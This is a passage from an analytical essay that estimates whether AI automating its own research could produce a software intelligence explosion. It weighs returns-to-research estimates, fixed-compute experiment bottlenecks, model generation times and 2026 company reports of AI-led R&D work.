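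Tadepalli's central estimate for efficiency is 1.07 (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52), because the efficiency of AI software has grown about 2.5-fold a year while staff at the leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold. His estimate for capability is 3.45 (0.60 to 8.22). In 49% of 200,000 random draws of the uncertain inputs, both parameters exceeded 1. He stresses that this percentage depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs, so it is not the probability of an explosion.

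The capability estimate is uncertain. Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli infers the share that AI can do from METR's time horizons, assuming that a model can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it. He calculates from the lengths of 96 of METR's tasks that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. If people now did all the work, three doublings would leave them with about 6% of it.

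Time horizons are measured on well-defined tasks that a computer can check, and METR found that models are much worse at designing new tests of AI. If choosing what to study is a separate skill that improves slowly, the human share of the work will shrink more slowly than one would expect from time horizons. Tadepalli considers efficiency the more likely bottleneck because it had the lower returns in 80% of draws, but this result depends on how he measures capability.

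### Experiments on a fixed number of computers

Tadepalli's model includes the computers that run automated researchers but not the ones those researchers need for experiments. This omission could matter a great deal because researchers had more computing power every year in the past, and some of the progress attributed to them in r may have come from that increase.

To estimate the effect roughly, suppose that computing power for experiments has grown fivefold a year, like the compute used to train the largest models, and that people and experiments contribute equally to progress. Research inputs would then have grown about 3.4-fold a year instead of 2.4-fold, which would lower r from 1.07 to about 0.75. If AI adds researchers but the number of experiments stays fixed, only half of the research input grows with the technology, and the effective value of r falls to about 0.37. Each doubling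 of efficiency would then take about 1.8 times as long as the last.

Forethought replies that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the same computers can run more of them. In the calculation above, r would then stay at 0.75 instead of falling to 0.37. Researchers can also learn from small experiments. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Automated researchers might also find more bugs before they run an experiment and end experiments sooner when they are failing. Even so, Forethought lowered its best guess for r from between 1 and 4 to between about 0.5 and 2 when hardware is held fixed.

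The MIT study from the previous section suggests a larger reduction. It traced most past gains in training efficiency to innovations that help more as models grow, and a company with fixed hardware couldn't keep growing its models in the same way. In Tadepalli's summary of that study, the gains that did not depend on scale were only 2.6-fold between 2012 and 2023, or about 9% a year. Dividing that by the growth in research staff gives an r of about 0.1, which would rule out an explosion.

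At the other extreme, Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that training efficiency improves about sixfold a year, which would give an r of about 2.1. Tadepalli found that learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether his model produces an explosion, more than all his other inputs combined. He prefers to measure how quickly the cost of running a model of a given ability falls, because that cost determines how many automated researchers a company can afford. The estimate from his main source is 3.2-fold a year, but it relies on the prices of a few freely available models over about a year and a half.

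### The time each generation takes

Even with enough computers, it takes time to train a new model, test it and put it to work. Ord calls the length of one such cycle the generation time. He proves that, however large each improvement is, progress can't become infinite in finite time unless the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero.

In Forethought's second example, successive doublings take 2, 1.5, 1.1 and 0.8 months, and so on. If every doubling requires a new model and a new model takes at least a month, the fourth doubling and all later ones take a month each. Software then improves 64-fold in eight months, whereas without the one-month minimum it would improve without limit. Growth is still extremely fast, but it is only exponential from the fourth doubling on.

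Companies could shorten the time between model generations by using some of their efficiency gains to train faster. If algorithms made training 30 times as efficient, a company could use a factor of 10 to make its next model larger and the remaining factor of 3 to finish training in a third of the time. Some improvements, such as better prompts and tools, don't require a new model. Forethought therefore expects training time to delay an explosion rather than prevent one. Ord thinks progress would probably stop accelerating once the time between generations could no longer fall.

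He also found a kind of growth between the two usual cases. If the growth rate of A is proportional to log(A), progress accelerates forever but never becomes infinite. Standard models can't produce this result because they assume growth depends on a fixed power of A. So evidence of faster-than-exponential progress would not by itself imply that progress would ever become infinite.

### The evidence from 2026

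AI companies report that their models are doing much more of the research. Anthropic (September 2026), in a post on measuring the pace of AI development, claims that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The company divided this work into 378 kinds of task and weighted them by staff time. Its own models made the ratings. People still supervised the work that Claude led.

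In *Research Acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI claims, based on its own measurement, to have reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, September 2026) reports that people still had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours.

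Automating a quarter of the work doesn't make research much faster if the other tasks hold it back. In Tadepalli's model, if AI could do 26% of tasks entirely by itself and had unlimited computing power, research capacity would be at most 2.2 times what people could achieve alone. With stronger bottlenecks, equivalent to Jones's θ of −1, it would be at most 1.8 times. Anthropic's figures are therefore consistent with its report that AI has not produced a sustained doubling of its pace of progress, and with METR's finding that the company's capability index has recently risen 1.9 times as fast as before. The close match is probably partly luck, because Claude also helps with tasks that it doesn't lead, and a capability index doesn't measure research capacity.

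A one-off doubling of research capacity, like a one-off doubling of a budget, would give only a limited lead rather than an explosion. For acceleration to sustain itself, AI's contribution has to keep growing fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, concludes that the feedback from AI progress into AI research is not yet strong enough to do this.

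Anthropic's figures can be used for a crude check of Tadepalli's capability condition. The share of work that Claude doesn't lead fell from about 99% to 74% in six months. If it kept shrinking at that rate, capability returns would be about 1.7, which is above the threshold but only half of Tadepalli's central estimate. But this figure includes progress from larger models. If software accounted for 46% of the change, the share that Tadepalli uses for time horizons, capability returns would be about 0.8. Two self-reported observations aren't enough to determine which side of the threshold Anthropic is on, and the share of work that AI leads could grow faster or slower as it reaches harder tasks.

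AI companies are still adding staff and computers, so it is also hard to tell from current progress how much of the acceleration would continue if hardware were fixed. A company could learn more by giving a few research teams a constant supply of computing power for a year, letting only some of them use the newest models, and comparing how much more efficient each team made its software.
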